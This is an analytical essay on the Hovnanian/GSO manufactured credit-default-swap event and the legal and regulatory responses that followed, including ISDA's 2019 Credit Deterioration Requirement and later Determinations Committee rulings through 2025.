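Solus Alternative Asset Management, a hedge fund that had sold protection on Hovnanian, alleged that GSO was trying to escape a losing bet. In late 2016 Hovnanian's unsecured notes traded at about 60 cents on the dollar. Solus thought investors were too pessimistic and eventually sold $260 million of protection, while GSO bought hundreds of millions. In July 2017 Hovnanian refinanced more than $700 million of its other debt, and the unsecured notes rose to nearly their full value. By Solus's account, GSO was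 then paying tens of millions of dollars a year for protection that looked very unlikely to pay out, so it set out to "bribe" the company into defaulting.

Judge Swain, however, found that GSO had bought a substantial amount of protection in anticipation of the deal, and Mollett's idea came five months before the July refinancing. Both accounts could be partly right, since GSO may have bought some protection before it had a plan and some afterwards. *By Indirections Find Directions Out* (2018), a review of the case by the law firm K&L Gates, puts the total protection at $333 million and follows Solus's version of the motive. The judge's version is more worrying for protection sellers, because it means that some of them sold to a buyer who was already working out how to cause the default.

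### Which clause each step satisfied

Hovnanian announced the deal on December 28, 2017. GSO would lend it $132.5 million for nine years at 5 percent to pay off the 7 percent notes. Solus pointed out that an index of debt from similarly weak companies yielded about 10.6 percent at the time.

Investors who held Hovnanian's 8 percent notes due in 2019 could exchange them for cash and two new notes, one paying 13.5 percent and due in 2026, the other paying 5 percent and due in 2040. A Hovnanian subsidiary, Sunrise Trail, would buy $26 million of the 8 percent notes, and Hovnanian promised the holders of the new notes that it would pay Sunrise Trail no interest until the old notes matured. The first payment it would miss was $1.04 million, due on May 1, 2018.

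Under the standard CDS terms, a failure to pay occurs when a company misses payments totaling at least $1 million on its obligations and any grace period has run out. The terms of the debt at that time determine what was due. Each part of the plan either met one of these requirements or avoided a side effect.

| What Hovnanian and GSO arranged | Why it mattered |
|---|---|
| The subsidiary bought $26 million of notes, on which six months' interest is $1.04 million | The missed payment had to reach $1 million |
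| The subsidiary kept the notes instead of cancelling them | The payment had to be due on an existing obligation, though not to an outside creditor |
| The subsidiary stated that it had not waived its interest | With a waiver, nothing would have been due on May 1 |
| Hovnanian promised not to pay the interest before the notes matured | The 30-day grace period had to end without payment |
| The defaulted notes came to only $26 million | A larger default would have let Hovnanian's other lenders demand their money |
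| Hovnanian issued 5 percent notes due in 2040 | The payout depends on the price of the cheapest eligible debt |

Much of this was undisputed. Judge Swain found that Hovnanian had enough money to pay the interest, that the parties meant the missed payment to trigger the swaps, and that they designed the 5 percent notes partly to increase the payout. Solus alleged that all this amounted to fraud and that the default had no legitimate purpose. The forecast that the 5 percent notes would trade at about 50 cents on the dollar also came from Solus, which cited an analyst at an investment bank.

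The Codere and iHeart cases had each involved a default, but Hovnanian's was the first of the three to also create a new bond, the 5 percent notes. Solus argued that Hovnanian could have offered a single new note at 9.3 percent, for about the same cost to the company and the same value to investors. Kramer Levin, another law firm that followed the case, noted that debt due in 2040 gave Hovnanian more flexibility. A builder might well want 22 years to repay, but it is harder to see why anyone would lend to it for that long at half the usual rate unless a low bond price was useful to them.

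Sunrise Trail had bought its notes knowing that it would receive no interest, and it could neither sell nor enforce them. Solus also argued from the wording of the contract that this amounted to a waiver, so no interest payment would be due and none could be missed. The committee had rejected a similar argument over iHeart, deciding that a creditor's promise not to sue did not change the debt. Solus later asked the court to declare that Sunrise Trail had waived its interest, but the case ended before anyone ruled on this.

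### What $100 million of protection was worth

Arranging a credit event pays when (1 − p)(1 − q)L exceeds k, where p is the chance that the company would have defaulted anyway, q is the chance that the committee refuses to count the event, L is the payout and k is the cost of arranging it. Only Hovnanian could miss the payment, so k was mainly what GSO had to spend to persuade it to do so.

The terms of the loan give a rough figure for k. If lenders would normally have demanded 10.6 percent, a nine-year loan of $132.5 million that pays 5 percent is worth about $91 million, so GSO gave up about $42 million by making it. Spread over $333 million of protection, that is $12.5 million for every $100 million.

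If p is one in ten and the committee is certain to count the event, the result depends on the price of Hovnanian's cheapest debt.

| Cheapest debt, cents on the dollar | Payout on $100 million | Gain from arranging the default | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | $3 million | $2.7 million | −$9.8 million |
| 82 | $18 million | $16.2 million | $3.7 million |
| 50 | $50 million | $45 million | $32.5 million |
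| 32 | $68 million | $61.2 million | $48.7 million |

The first row uses the example from Solus's complaint, in which all of Hovnanian's existing debt was priced near or above full value. The second row uses a price that Kramer Levin reported in March 2018 for some older 2 percent Hovnanian notes. If those notes were eligible for the auction, the scheme might have made a little money without the new bond. The new bond made it very profitable. The 2040 notes traded at about 32 cents on the dollar that March, well below the 50 cents Solus had cited.

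At 50 cents, the scheme would have been unprofitable only if the committee refused to count such events about 72 percent of the time. The committee had ruled unanimously for protection buyers in both the Codere and iHeart cases.

These estimates leave out several smaller items, such as the extra credit GSO promised Hovnanian at slightly below market rates. They also leave out GSO's roughly 3 million Hovnanian shares, which rose about 15 percent after the announcement.

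GSO was also one of Hovnanian's largest lenders. By Solus's figures, GSO owned about $127 million of the 8 percent notes and $136 million of secured notes. But this default would have cost GSO nothing as a lender, because Hovnanian planned to withhold interest only from its own subsidiary. Limiting each protection buyer's payout to its actual loss would therefore have stopped the trade, but requiring buyers to own the company's debt would not have, at least for most of GSO's position.

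### A default that never became a credit event

Rumours of the plan were in the press by mid-November 2017, and a group of investment funds wrote to Hovnanian to object. Solus offered the company a cheap loan of its own, on which Hovnanian would be in default if any missed payment counted as a credit event under the swaps. Hovnanian judged GSO's offer better for its shareholders and took it.

Solus sued on January 11, 2018, and asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the deal. Judge Swain refused on January 29, the day the exchange offer closed. She did not decide whether the trade was lawful, though some later commentary treated her ruling as approval. A court grants a preliminary injunction only to prevent harm that money cannot repair later, and she concluded that Solus faced no such harm. If Solus lost money on its swaps, the auction would show how much, and a court could order the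 defendants to compensate it.

Solus had also argued that the deal endangered the whole CDS market. The judge replied that Solus had cited no case in which a court found irreparable harm based on harm to the public alone. She also described CDS traders as a fairly insular and sophisticated group who could rewrite their own contracts through ISDA. Robert Pickel, ISDA's former chief executive and Solus's expert witness, had testified that they could not easily do so. He said that traders need a clear rule and that a ban on arranged defaults would require somebody to examine a company's intentions. The judge was unpersuaded because lawyers had already published several proposals for a ban.

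The deal closed on February 1. According to Builder's *Hovnanian Completes Debt Restructuring*, investors exchanged $170.2 million of the old notes, and Hovnanian issued $90.1 million of the new 5 percent notes.

In April someone asked the Determinations Committee whether it could exclude a bond from an auction if the bond would make the final price artificially low. K&L Gates reports that the committee declined to consider the question. Four days later the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates much of the US derivatives market, warned that manufactured credit events might be market manipulation.

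Hovnanian missed the payment on May 1 as planned. GSO was by then under some pressure. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Blackstone Unit Acknowledges Hovnanian Swaps Backlash* reports that GSO said it could support "appropriate changes" to the contracts.

On May 30, shortly before the grace period ended, the parties settled. GSO agreed to change the terms of the 2040 notes so that Hovnanian could pay the interest, and Hovnanian paid it that day. Because the payment arrived within the grace period, there was no failure to pay and the committee had nothing to rule on. GSO also agreed not to support any future default of this kind at Hovnanian, and Solus dropped its lawsuit. Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Solus Settle Fight Over Hovnanian CDS Trade* (2018) reports that Hovnanian paid nothing to settle and kept GSO's cheap financing.

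GSO may have made some money too. Goldman Sachs had also sold protection on Hovnanian, and Bloomberg reports that Goldman got rid of most of that position in May, much of it to GSO. A protection buyer who takes over a seller's position cancels out part of its own. If that is what happened, GSO had already turned some of its protection into cash, at a price that reflected the default it was about to call off. The terms were not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much GSO made.

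### What protection sellers could expect

The columnist Matt Levine cheerfully made the case for these trades in BloombergQuint's *Blackstone May Do Its Cleverest CDS Trade Again*. In his account, GSO owns a contract that becomes valuable if the company defaults. GSO gets the company to default, collects on the contract, and gives the company some of the money as a cheap loan.

In its motion to dismiss the lawsuit, GSO Capital Partners (2018) cited a clause in ISDA's 2014 definitions that lets parties to a CDS do business with the reference entity as though the CDS did not exist, even if this might cause a credit event. Traders knew about Codere and iHeart, and ISDA had published the 2014 definitions after Codere and had not changed them after iHeart. GSO therefore argued that nobody who sold protection in 2017 could claim to be surprised.

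The clause gives GSO only limited help because it protects a bank that would have made the same loan without any swaps. A bank with separate lending and trading departments needs that protection. GSO would not have lent to Hovnanian at 5 percent without its swaps, and Judge Swain found that the pricing of the financing reflected the profit GSO expected from them. A court might still have read the clause broadly, because it plainly refers to dealings that cause a credit event.

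Solus replied that traders price protection on the assumption that the borrower will try to pay. Pickel gave evidence that traders expect companies to avoid default where they can, to protect their reputations and their access to credit, and the judge accepted that traders work this way. Pickel also wrote that if manufactured defaults spread, nobody would be able to price the contracts properly. IFR, a financial news service, reported that Solus was paying him $900 an hour. Goldman Sachs, which also had a position at stake, took the same side. Euromoney's *Blackstone’s ‘rigged’ debt exchange might be a restructuring too far* called it slightly surreal that Goldman and a large hedge fund were begging other traders to play fair.

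Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CDS Market Integrity After Hovnanian* (2018) sets out the argument of GSO's expert, Robert Selvaggio, that the market would adjust. A company is a good candidate for an arranged default only if it needs to refinance, has suitable terms in its other debts and can issue a bond that will trade cheaply. Sellers can find out most of this from public documents and charge more for protection on such companies. The extra uncertainty might attract investors who enjoy this sort of contest, which would make the contracts easier to trade.

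The prices partly support both sides. In the last months of 2017 the cost of protection on Hovnanian rose sharply while its bonds barely moved, so traders could price an arranged default once they had heard about it. But this did not help anyone who had already sold protection. Solus put its paper losses at more than $60 million before Hovnanian had missed any payment. The price of protection also becomes a poor guide to a company's health, which lenders and regulators use it to judge, once it depends on the chance of a deal with a hedge fund.

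Sellers also often lack the information they need to price the risk of an arranged default. Public documents show whether a company could profit from one, but not whether a buyer of protection is already talking to the company's finance chief, as Mollett was for most of 2017. Even if a seller charges every buyer more to cover this risk, a fund that is planning such a default still pays less than the protection is worth to it.

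A credit event would also have affected people who had not chosen to bet on Hovnanian. The company was one of 100 in a widely traded index of CDS on riskier borrowers, and every contract on that index would have paid out a small amount. Solus counted $83.5 billion in contracts on the index.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thought that traders had stayed calm partly because there had been so few arranged defaults. There were still few in early 2018, but *Dark Knights* (Danis and Gamba, 2020) quotes a later count from the CFTC, which found six cases of CDS investors using "similar strategies" in the ten years from 2006 and 14 in the next two and a half years. These include sellers who prevented defaults as well as buyers who arranged them. The figures seem to support Pickel's forecast that the practice would spread. His forecast that the market would then become impossible to price is much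 harder to confirm, since trading in CDS continued.

### Why the law gave Solus little help

American securities law forbids manipulation in connection with the purchase or sale of a security, and a CDS on a single company counts as a security. Courts treat manipulation as a kind of deception, so someone must put false information into the market or create a false impression of supply and demand.

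GSO's simplest answer was that it had deceived nobody. Hovnanian disclosed in public filings that the missed interest might cause a credit event, and it told bondholders in a separate document that GSO was a net buyer of protection. K&L Gates noted that Hovnanian did not seem to have disclosed how much protection GSO held, but anyone who read the filings could work out the plan. Kramer Levin expected Solus to struggle because of these disclosures.

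Disclosure protects people who are still deciding whether to trade, but it does little for a seller who has already committed. GSO argued that Solus could have hedged once the press reported the plan in November, but by then a hedge would have cost a good part of what Solus stood to lose.

GSO also argued that nobody had bought or sold CDS in the refinancing itself, so any manipulation was not "in connection with" a trade. It pointed out that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had proposed a rule in 2010 against manipulating payments under existing swaps and had not adopted it by the time of the lawsuit. This suggests that existing law did not forbid such manipulation, but a regulator may also propose a rule to clarify what the law already forbids.

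Fletcher disapproved of the deals but agreed with GSO about the law. These transactions involve no fraud or misrepresentation, and the parties usually disclose what they must, so the existing rules on manipulation are unlikely to cover them. Regulators took a harder line in June 2019, when the SEC, the CFTC and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority jointly condemned "opportunistic strategies" in the market. Fletcher proposes widening the legal concept of an artificial price to cover genuine transactions that distort prices as well as deceptive ones.

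Solus would also have had difficulty bringing a claim under contract law. New York law implies a duty of good faith in every contract, which stops each side from destroying the other's right to the benefits of the bargain. But only the parties to a contract owe each other this duty. Solus had sold its protection to dealers, who had done nothing wrong, and Hovnanian was not a party to any CDS.

Solus would have faced difficulties even if it had sold directly to GSO. In *Good Hill v. Deutsche Bank*, two related hedge funds made a deal with the issuer of the debt behind their CDS, and the bank on the other side of the CDS objected. According to the Hedge Fund Law Report, a New York appeals court held that the funds could pursue their own interests without regard for the harm to the bank. Courts are also reluctant to use the duty of good faith to forbid what a contract expressly allows, and the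 ISDA clause at least arguably allowed GSO's loan. Fletcher concluded that the duty does not invalidate these deals and proposed imposing a duty of good faith on the market's intermediaries.

An older rule, that a party may not rely on a condition it has wrongfully brought about, seems to fit this case almost exactly. If a homeowner must pay a builder once an architect approves the work, and the homeowner bribes the architect to withhold approval, a court will order the homeowner to pay anyway. By the same reasoning, a protection buyer who causes a default should not be able to collect on it.

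"Wrongfully" usually means that someone has broken a duty under the contract, such as the duty of good faith, so the rule fails here for the same reasons. The rule also works between two parties, whereas a credit event settles every standard contract on the company at once. Many banks that held protection on Hovnanian had nothing to do with GSO's plan, and misconduct by GSO would not have justified refusing to pay them. To stop arranged defaults for everybody, the industry needed to change the definition of a credit event, which ISDA did in 2019.

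Solus also claimed that GSO had interfered with its business relationships. New York courts generally require malice or an independently unlawful act for such a claim, and acting to make money is neither malicious nor unlawful in itself.

### When intervention helps the company

Danis and Gamba dispute the usual view that CDS investors harm companies by interfering in their affairs. They start from Bolton and Oehmke's theory of the empty creditor, in which CDS protection makes a lender harder to cheat but too willing to let the company fail. They then let the seller of protection intervene as well.

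In a simple version of their model, a company owes a lender $100 million, and the lender has bought protection on $80 million of it. The company does badly and is worth only $50 million if it stays open and nothing if it closes. The lender will not accept less than the $80 million the swaps would pay, and the company cannot offer that much. So the company closes, and the protection seller pays the lender $80 million.

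The seller can do better by putting $30 million into the company. The company can then offer the lender $80 million, the lender accepts, and the business, worth $50 million, stays open. The seller has spent $30 million instead of $80 million. The more protection the lender has bought, the more the seller loses if the company closes, and the more reason the seller has to rescue it. Lenders know this, so they buy a lot of protection. They can then lend more cheaply because the company can't bargain their claims down as far.

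The seller charges a premium even when no credit event happens in the model, and that premium pays for the rescues. Under some assumptions, the company never closes and invests as much as it would in an ideal market.

Danis and Gamba include Hovnanian in their list of interventions, but their result does not justify what GSO did. In their model, the benefit comes from saving companies that would otherwise close, and Hovnanian was in no immediate danger of closing. No one in the model pays a company to default on a debt it has the money to repay. The model also leaves out investors who buy protection without lending, and its lenders never insure more than they are owed, but by Solus's and K&L Gates's figures, GSO held more protection on Hovnanian than Hovnanian debt.

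The model applies better to Solus's offer, since Solus had sold protection and was offering a cheap loan to prevent a credit event. It also helps explain why such an offer might fail. Danis and Gamba predict more bankruptcies when protection is spread over many sellers, because each gains too little from a rescue to pay for it. They warn that this result can break down when people are unsure how many sellers there are, and they suggest requiring large sellers to disclose their positions.

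Solus estimated that about $600 million of protection on Hovnanian was outstanding after offsetting positions. At an auction price of 50 cents on the dollar, the sellers together would have lost about $300 million. Solus's share would have been $130 million, while GSO stood to collect about $167 million on its own. If the sellers had acted together, they could have outbid GSO for Hovnanian's cooperation. But Solus alone had less at stake than GSO, and any loan it made to prevent the default would have saved the other sellers more than it saved Solus.

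## 2018–2026: requiring that a default have a financial cause

GSO's plan for Hovnanian drew official objections before the company had missed a payment. On April 11, 2018, ISDA's board warned that "narrowly tailored defaults", its name for defaults that trigger the swaps but barely affect the company, could harm the efficiency, reliability and fairness of the market. The CFTC's staff objected on April 24, pointing out that traders price protection assuming that companies try to avoid default. In December, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said that manufactured events could severely harm confidence in credit derivatives.

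The two warnings in April may have helped push GSO towards its settlement in May, but neither the warnings nor the settlement changed any contract. Under the standard terms, the next company to copy Hovnanian would still have triggered the swaps on its debt.

### The Credit Deterioration Requirement

On March 6, 2019, ISDA (2019) circulated a draft amendment together with its reasoning. The working group had concluded that nobody could write an exhaustive definition of an arranged default, so it chose to distinguish such defaults from ordinary ones by their cause. A company normally misses a payment because its finances have worsened, or its finances worsen after it misses one, but neither would have been true of Hovnanian.

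ISDA published the final text, the *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement*, on July 15, 2019. Under the new definition, a missed payment counts as a credit event only if it directly or indirectly results from, or results in, a deterioration in the reference entity's creditworthiness or financial condition. ISDA calls this the Credit Deterioration Requirement. It applies to companies, including banks, but not to states.

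The definition of a restructuring already contained a similar test, but it accepts only events that result from financial deterioration. ISDA added "or result in" to the new test to cover accidents. If a clerk's error makes a healthy company miss a payment and its lenders then demand their money back, people who bought protection have suffered the kind of loss they insured against.

The committee has to infer the cause from whatever information it has, so the clause comes with guidance that lists six signs that the requirement is not met. Hovnanian's plan would have shown five of them.

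| Sign that the requirement is not met | Hovnanian's plan |
|---|---|
| The company agreed to miss the payment, and an essential purpose was to benefit a CDS buyer or seller | GSO lent cheaply in return for the missed payment |
| The company also agreed to issue debt likely to be the cheapest in the auction | It issued 5 percent notes due in 2040 |
| The missed payment does not let other lenders demand early repayment | The defaulted notes came to only $26 million |
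| The company had enough money to pay its debts | Judge Swain found that it could pay the interest |
| The company pays promptly once the grace period is over | No: it promised not to pay until the notes matured |
| Only affiliates, or others unlikely to enforce the debt, hold it | Its own subsidiary held the notes |

The guidance also lists signs that the requirement is met, such as an announcement of financial distress, the hiring of restructuring advisers, a failed attempt to refinance, or an unpaid debt with many holders. In Hovnanian's case, the clearest sign is that May 1 was a scheduled interest date under the notes' original terms. No single sign is conclusive, but it is hard to see how a committee following this guidance could have counted the default.

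iHeart would have been a closer call. Its finances were dreadful, but it left its subsidiary unpaid to stop certain creditors from gaining a claim on its assets, and it had the money to pay. The guidance requires a causal link between the missed payment and the deterioration, so being in trouble at the time is not enough. On the other hand, a healthy company would hardly have needed to go to such lengths to keep creditors away from its assets.

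Codere's late payment might have fallen under an exception for rescues. A lender that has hedged with CDS may reject a restructuring that would leave its protection worthless. The guidance therefore allows a company to agree with such lenders to miss a payment and trigger the swaps, if this helps a genuine restructuring succeed and the company would otherwise probably go bankrupt. Codere was restructuring its debts and needed money. But ISDA wrote the exception for lenders protecting loans they had already made, and GSO was offering Codere a new loan. A committee would have had to decide the deal's real purpose. Robert Pickel had told the court in the Hovnanian case that traders did not want that kind of inquiry into intentions.

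### Presumptions and adoption

The committee may presume that the requirement is met unless it has information to the contrary, and it has no duty to investigate. Without this presumption, a bank collecting on a genuine default might have to prove why another company ran out of money. But a fund and a company that keep their arrangement secret will probably get their credit event. Hovnanian's plan was easy to recognise largely because the company had described it in public filings.

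ISDA made several changes between March and July. It told committees that find evidence on both sides to weigh it in light of the clause's purpose and the wider context. It also conceded that the clause might exclude missed payments that nobody had arranged, and it added a paragraph that reduces this risk. When a law, a currency control or a dispute over the company's legal authority has blocked a payment, the committee may presume that financial deterioration caused the obstacle. This presumption is often false, but it keeps contracts paying out in situations where they always had.

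A new clause changes old contracts only if the parties agree to amend them, and the restructuring reform of 2001 had left many unchanged. This time ISDA offered a protocol, a standard amendment that took effect between any two firms that had both signed it. Simmons & Simmons' *ISDA publishes Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Protocol (the NTCE Protocol)* (2019) warned that a firm that had bought much more protection than it had sold might not want to sign, because the amendment narrowed the circumstances in which it would be paid. A firm also could not sign for only some of its contracts. ISDA let the most important firms join first so that others could see the support before deciding.

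Over 1,300 parties signed, according to Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020), and the changes took effect on January 27, 2020. New contracts on companies have included the clause by default since then.

### A bond made to be cheap

To reduce what an arranged default can pay, ISDA also changed how much debt a bond counts for when someone delivers it to settle a swap. Cadwalader's *ISDA Working Group Proposes Further CDS Definition Changes* describes this as a separate proposal that followed the one of March 2019. Before the change, a bond that a company had sold for half its face value could arguably count at full face value.

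Under the new terms, a bond issued for less than 95 percent of face value counts at its issue price on the first day, and the amount counted rises in a straight line to face value at maturity, unless the law already reduces the claim. A 20-year bond with a face value of $100, sold for $50, counts as $50 of debt at first and $62.50 after five years. If it trades at $50 on the day of issue, a buyer settling $100 of protection that day must deliver two such bonds, which are worth $100 together, and gains nothing.

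Hovnanian's cheap bond came from an exchange, so nobody had paid cash for it. For exchanges, the new terms use the amount of old debt that holders gave up instead of a cash price. If holders receive several new bonds, the contract's calculation agent divides the old amount among them according to their interest rates, maturities and other terms. Hovnanian's creditors received a 13.5 percent note along with the 5 percent one due in 2040. The 5 percent note would have been allocated less of the old debt per dollar of face value, and would probably have counted for much less than its full amount.

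Under this rule, someone could still raise a payout by creating a cheap bond and paying holders enough to accept it. In a one-for-one exchange of old bonds for a single new bond, the new bond counts at full face value however low its interest rate. That treatment is reasonable when a failing company forces bad terms on its creditors, because protection should cover that loss.

### Whether uncertainty deters

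ISDA acknowledged in the March proposal that judging causes would be partly subjective, but argued that this uncertainty would discourage funds from arranging defaults, because an arrangement is worth less if the fund cannot be sure the default will count. Kramer Levin's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Events* reports that ISDA's steering committee wanted the uncertainty for this reason.

The argument can be checked with the earlier inequality, in which arranging a credit event pays when (1 − p)(1 − q)L exceeds k. The clause raises q, the chance that the committee refuses to count the event. For Hovnanian, k was about $12.5 million for every $100 million of protection. If p, the chance of a natural default, was one in ten, the refusal rate needed to stop the scheme depended heavily on the price of the cheapest debt.

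| Cheapest debt, cents on the dollar | Refusal rate at which the scheme breaks even |
|---|---|
| 32 | 80 percent |
| 50 | 72 percent |
| 82 | 23 percent |
| 97 | Unprofitable even if the committee never refuses |

If the committee had been equally likely to rule either way, the scheme would still have made about $10 million on average for every $100 million of protection with notes priced at 50 cents on the dollar. At 82 cents, roughly the price of Hovnanian's cheapest older notes, it would have lost more than $4 million on average. Moderate uncertainty about the ruling therefore deters such schemes only if the payout is also kept small, so the rule on cheap bonds may have protected sellers as much as the clause on causes did.

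ISDA's argument also assumes that the fund pays the company before it knows the ruling. GSO did lend in advance, but a fund could instead offer a loan whose interest rate falls only after the swaps pay. The fund would then bear the cost k only when it collects, so the condition becomes (1 − q)[(1 − p)L − k] > 0. The refusal rate no longer affects whether the scheme is profitable, as long as it has some chance of success. Such a loan would be excellent evidence of an arrangement, so the committee would probably refuse if it saw the terms. Near-certain refusal would stop the scheme, but ISDA's argument relied on uncertainty about the ruling.

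The uncertainty also affects buyers who have not arranged a default. A bank that buys protection so it can stop worrying about a loan gets less for its money if a committee might decide that a real default had the wrong cause. Carruzzo and colleagues had defended the literal reading of iHeart's contracts because traders need to know in advance what will count as a default. Committee members also have more room to favour their own positions when they must weigh signs of a default's cause than when they must decide only whether $1 million went unpaid.

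The presumption was ISDA's attempt to keep the uncertainty away from ordinary defaults. How well it works depends on how committees use it.

### Moving the debt instead

The requirement applies only to missed payments, so it does not affect a seller who prevents a default. In April 2018 the newspaper publisher McClatchy announced a plan to refinance its debt with Chatham Asset Management, a hedge fund that was one of its largest creditors and had reportedly sold protection on it. The new loans would have gone to a subsidiary, leaving almost no debt at the parent company, which was the company the swaps covered. Buyers would have held protection against a default that was very unlikely. The price of protection on McClatchy fell sharply on the news, even though the newspapers' prospects had not improved.

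In July McClatchy borrowed through the parent company after all, so the swaps still had debt to insure. But the 2019 amendments would not have stopped the original plan, because it involved no missed payment whose cause a committee could examine. Loans that keep a company alive until the swaps expire, as creditors alleged at RadioShack, fall outside the amendments for the same reason. Sellers were responsible for some of the 14 recent cases the CFTC counted, so the clause addressed only part of what had alarmed the regulators.

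### Windstream and defaults that do real harm

The words "or result in" leave another loophole, because a default that badly damages the company satisfies the requirement. Under the new clause, Hovnanian's default would have been more likely to count if it had been large enough to let other lenders demand repayment.

The clause still discourages arranged defaults because it makes a company's cooperation much more expensive. A company will miss a harmless payment in return for a cheap loan, but it would want far more to go through a real default. The agreement between the buyer and the company would also still count against the buyer. The protection is weaker when a buyer can cause a default without the company's consent.

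In 2015 the American telecoms company Windstream moved much of its network into a separate company and leased it back. The hedge fund Aurelius bought more than a quarter of one series of Windstream's bonds, and in 2017 it gave notice that the deal had broken a promise in those bonds. None of Windstream's other creditors had objected in the two years since the deal, and the company was paying its debts. Aurelius had reportedly also bought protection against a Windstream default, though outsiders could not see its position.

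On February 15, 2019, a federal court in New York ruled for Aurelius and held that Windstream's bonds were due immediately. Five days later, *Windstream Services, LLC* (2019), a submission to the Determinations Committee, argued that the company's inability to repay them was a failure to pay. Windstream filed for bankruptcy on February 25.

The Credit Deterioration Requirement did not yet exist, but it would have made no difference. Windstream made no arrangement with Aurelius and fought it for more than a year. The missed repayment led straight to bankruptcy, which the guidance lists as a sign that the requirement is met. Bankruptcy is also a separate credit event, and ISDA did not require it to have a financial cause.

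Whether the clause should have caught Aurelius is debatable. The court found that Windstream had broken its promise, and a bondholder with no swaps could have sued on the same grounds, but would probably have had little reason to, since a lawsuit that bankrupts a borrower usually hurts its lenders. If the reports of its position were right, Aurelius is a clearer example of the empty creditor than most of those Bolton and Oehmke listed.

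Borrowers responded by changing their loan and bond agreements. Many now take away the vote of a lender who would gain overall from the borrower's default, and require bondholders who declare a default to state that they would not gain overall from one. Some also bar complaints about transactions that the company disclosed more than two years earlier. Bolton and Oehmke had opposed taking votes away from protected lenders, but these terms affect only lenders whose protection exceeds their loans. The terms rely on lenders to report their own positions honestly, and they usually exempt banks that deal in CDS.

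Regulators took longer to act, with the SEC adopting Rule 9j-1 in June 2023. The rule forbids manipulating the price of a CDS on a single company or any payment under one. GSO had argued in 2018 that the SEC had never adopted such a rule. The new rule can apply to both buyers and sellers, whether or not anyone has missed a payment. The SEC had also proposed requiring investors to report large positions publicly, but it did not adopt that requirement alongside the rule.

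A penalty makes the committee's refusals much more effective. If a refusal had also brought GSO a $100 million fine, the break-even refusal rate on its $333 million of protection, at 50 cents on the dollar, would have dropped from 72 percent to 43 percent. A fund that discloses its arrangement gives the committee grounds to refuse, but the SEC's rule makes hiding the arrangement riskier because secrecy makes a charge of deception more likely.

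### How committees have used the clause

The first prominent test did not involve a hedge fund. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, a lender did not receive interest that the state-owned Russian Railways owed on a loan of 250 million Swiss francs. According to King & Spalding's *Russia’s Payment of Principal and Interest in Rubles of US Dollar-Denominated Debt* (2022), the company insisted that it had tried to pay but that compliance obligations at the banks handling the payment had prevented it. If that was true, the missed payment did not obviously result from the company's finances.

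The committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa found a failure to pay anyway. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *EMEA DC Meeting Statement* (2022) of April 11 devotes one sentence to the Credit Deterioration Requirement, noting without giving reasons that the committee had considered the guidance and concluded that the requirement was satisfied. The most likely explanation is the paragraph on payments blocked by law that ISDA added in July 2019. The outcome was probably right for lenders, who were not being paid, but the statement does not show how the committee would treat an arranged default.

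A later case produced a much fuller explanation. In November 2025 NFE Financing, a subsidiary of the American gas company New Fortress Energy, missed an interest payment of $163.8 million. On the surface the case somewhat resembled Hovnanian's, because New Fortress had agreed with a bank three days earlier not to make the payment, and holders of 70 percent of the notes then agreed to wait for their money.

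The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Americas Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee ("DC") Statement* (2025) works through the guidance in detail. Moody's had cut its rating of the notes from B3 to Ca in July, and New Fortress had hired restructuring advisers. Many different investors held the notes, and the payment date was the original one. The committee treated the agreement to wait for payment as evidence of distress, because lenders commonly grant more time to a borrower that cannot pay, and concluded that the requirement was met. This was an easy case, because the same facts would have pointed to a genuine default without any guidance, but the statement gives traders an example to compare other cases with.

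No committee appears to have refused a credit event under the clause between January 2020 and late 2026. The clause may have deterred arranged defaults so well that none came before a committee, or funds may have lost interest after Hovnanian for other reasons, including the regulators' threats and the bad publicity. There had been only a handful of these deals, so the record since 2020 is not enough to tell which explanation is right. ISDA does seem to have avoided the outcome its critics feared most, since no genuine buyer is known to have lost a payout because a committee misjudged the cause of a default.

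### Disputes the clause did not reach

The hardest rulings since 2020 have concerned other parts of the contracts. In the spring of 2022 Russia repaid a dollar bond late but within its grace period, and left out about $1.9 million of interest that had accrued during the delay. The clause requiring a financial cause does not apply to states, so the committee had only to decide whether Russia owed the money and whether the sum exceeded the $1 million threshold. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* (2022) of June 1 records 12 votes that a failure to pay had occurred and one, Citibank's, that it had not. A trivial sum thus triggered contracts on a country's entire foreign debt, but few people thought this unfair, since by then Russia plainly could not or would not keep paying foreign investors normally.

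In March 2023 the Swiss regulator wiped out about $17 billion of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds as part of the bank's rescue. Some investors argued that this was a government intervention, which is a separate credit event for banks. According to *DC rejects attempt to trigger Credit Suisse CDS*, an article in the trade publication Risk, the committee disagreed and also found that those bonds could not trigger the contracts. The contracts covered higher-ranking debt, whose holders had lost nothing, so people who bought protection hoping to collect on the riskier bonds had misunderstood what it covered.

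Ardagh, a maker of glass and metal containers, caused far more trouble. In July 2025 it announced a plan under which creditors would take over the company. Secured bondholders would receive new, lower-ranking debt, and unsecured bondholders shares. Most creditors had signed up by August, but the restructuring did not close until November 12. Protection buyers wanted to know when the restructuring had become a credit event, because contracts that expired before that date would pay nothing. Swissinfo reported that some buyers had closed their positions early.

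A restructuring counts once the company has agreed to it with enough creditors to bind the rest. The committee voted on four possible dates, but none won a supermajority, so it sent the question to three outside barristers. A European case had gone to outside reviewers only once before (The Irish Times, *Hedge funds battle over CDS of Coulson's junk-rated Ardagh*, 2026).

In the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Decision* (2025), the barristers held that creditors were bound by September 29, when enough of them had agreed to the terms Ardagh formally proposed. One side had argued that creditors were not bound while important conditions, as opposed to formalities, remained unmet. The barristers rejected this argument because its supporters had expressed the test in six different ways and because a committee would often not know which conditions remained. They stressed that the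 contracts need clarity and predictability.

Nobody disputed that Ardagh's financial decline had caused the restructuring, so the causal test already in that definition raised no difficulty. Lawyers instead spent weeks on the word "bind", which looks far more precise than "deterioration". Still, in a hard case the barristers' objections would also apply to the Credit Deterioration Requirement, because a committee would again have to weigh facts it may not have against a standard it cannot measure exactly.

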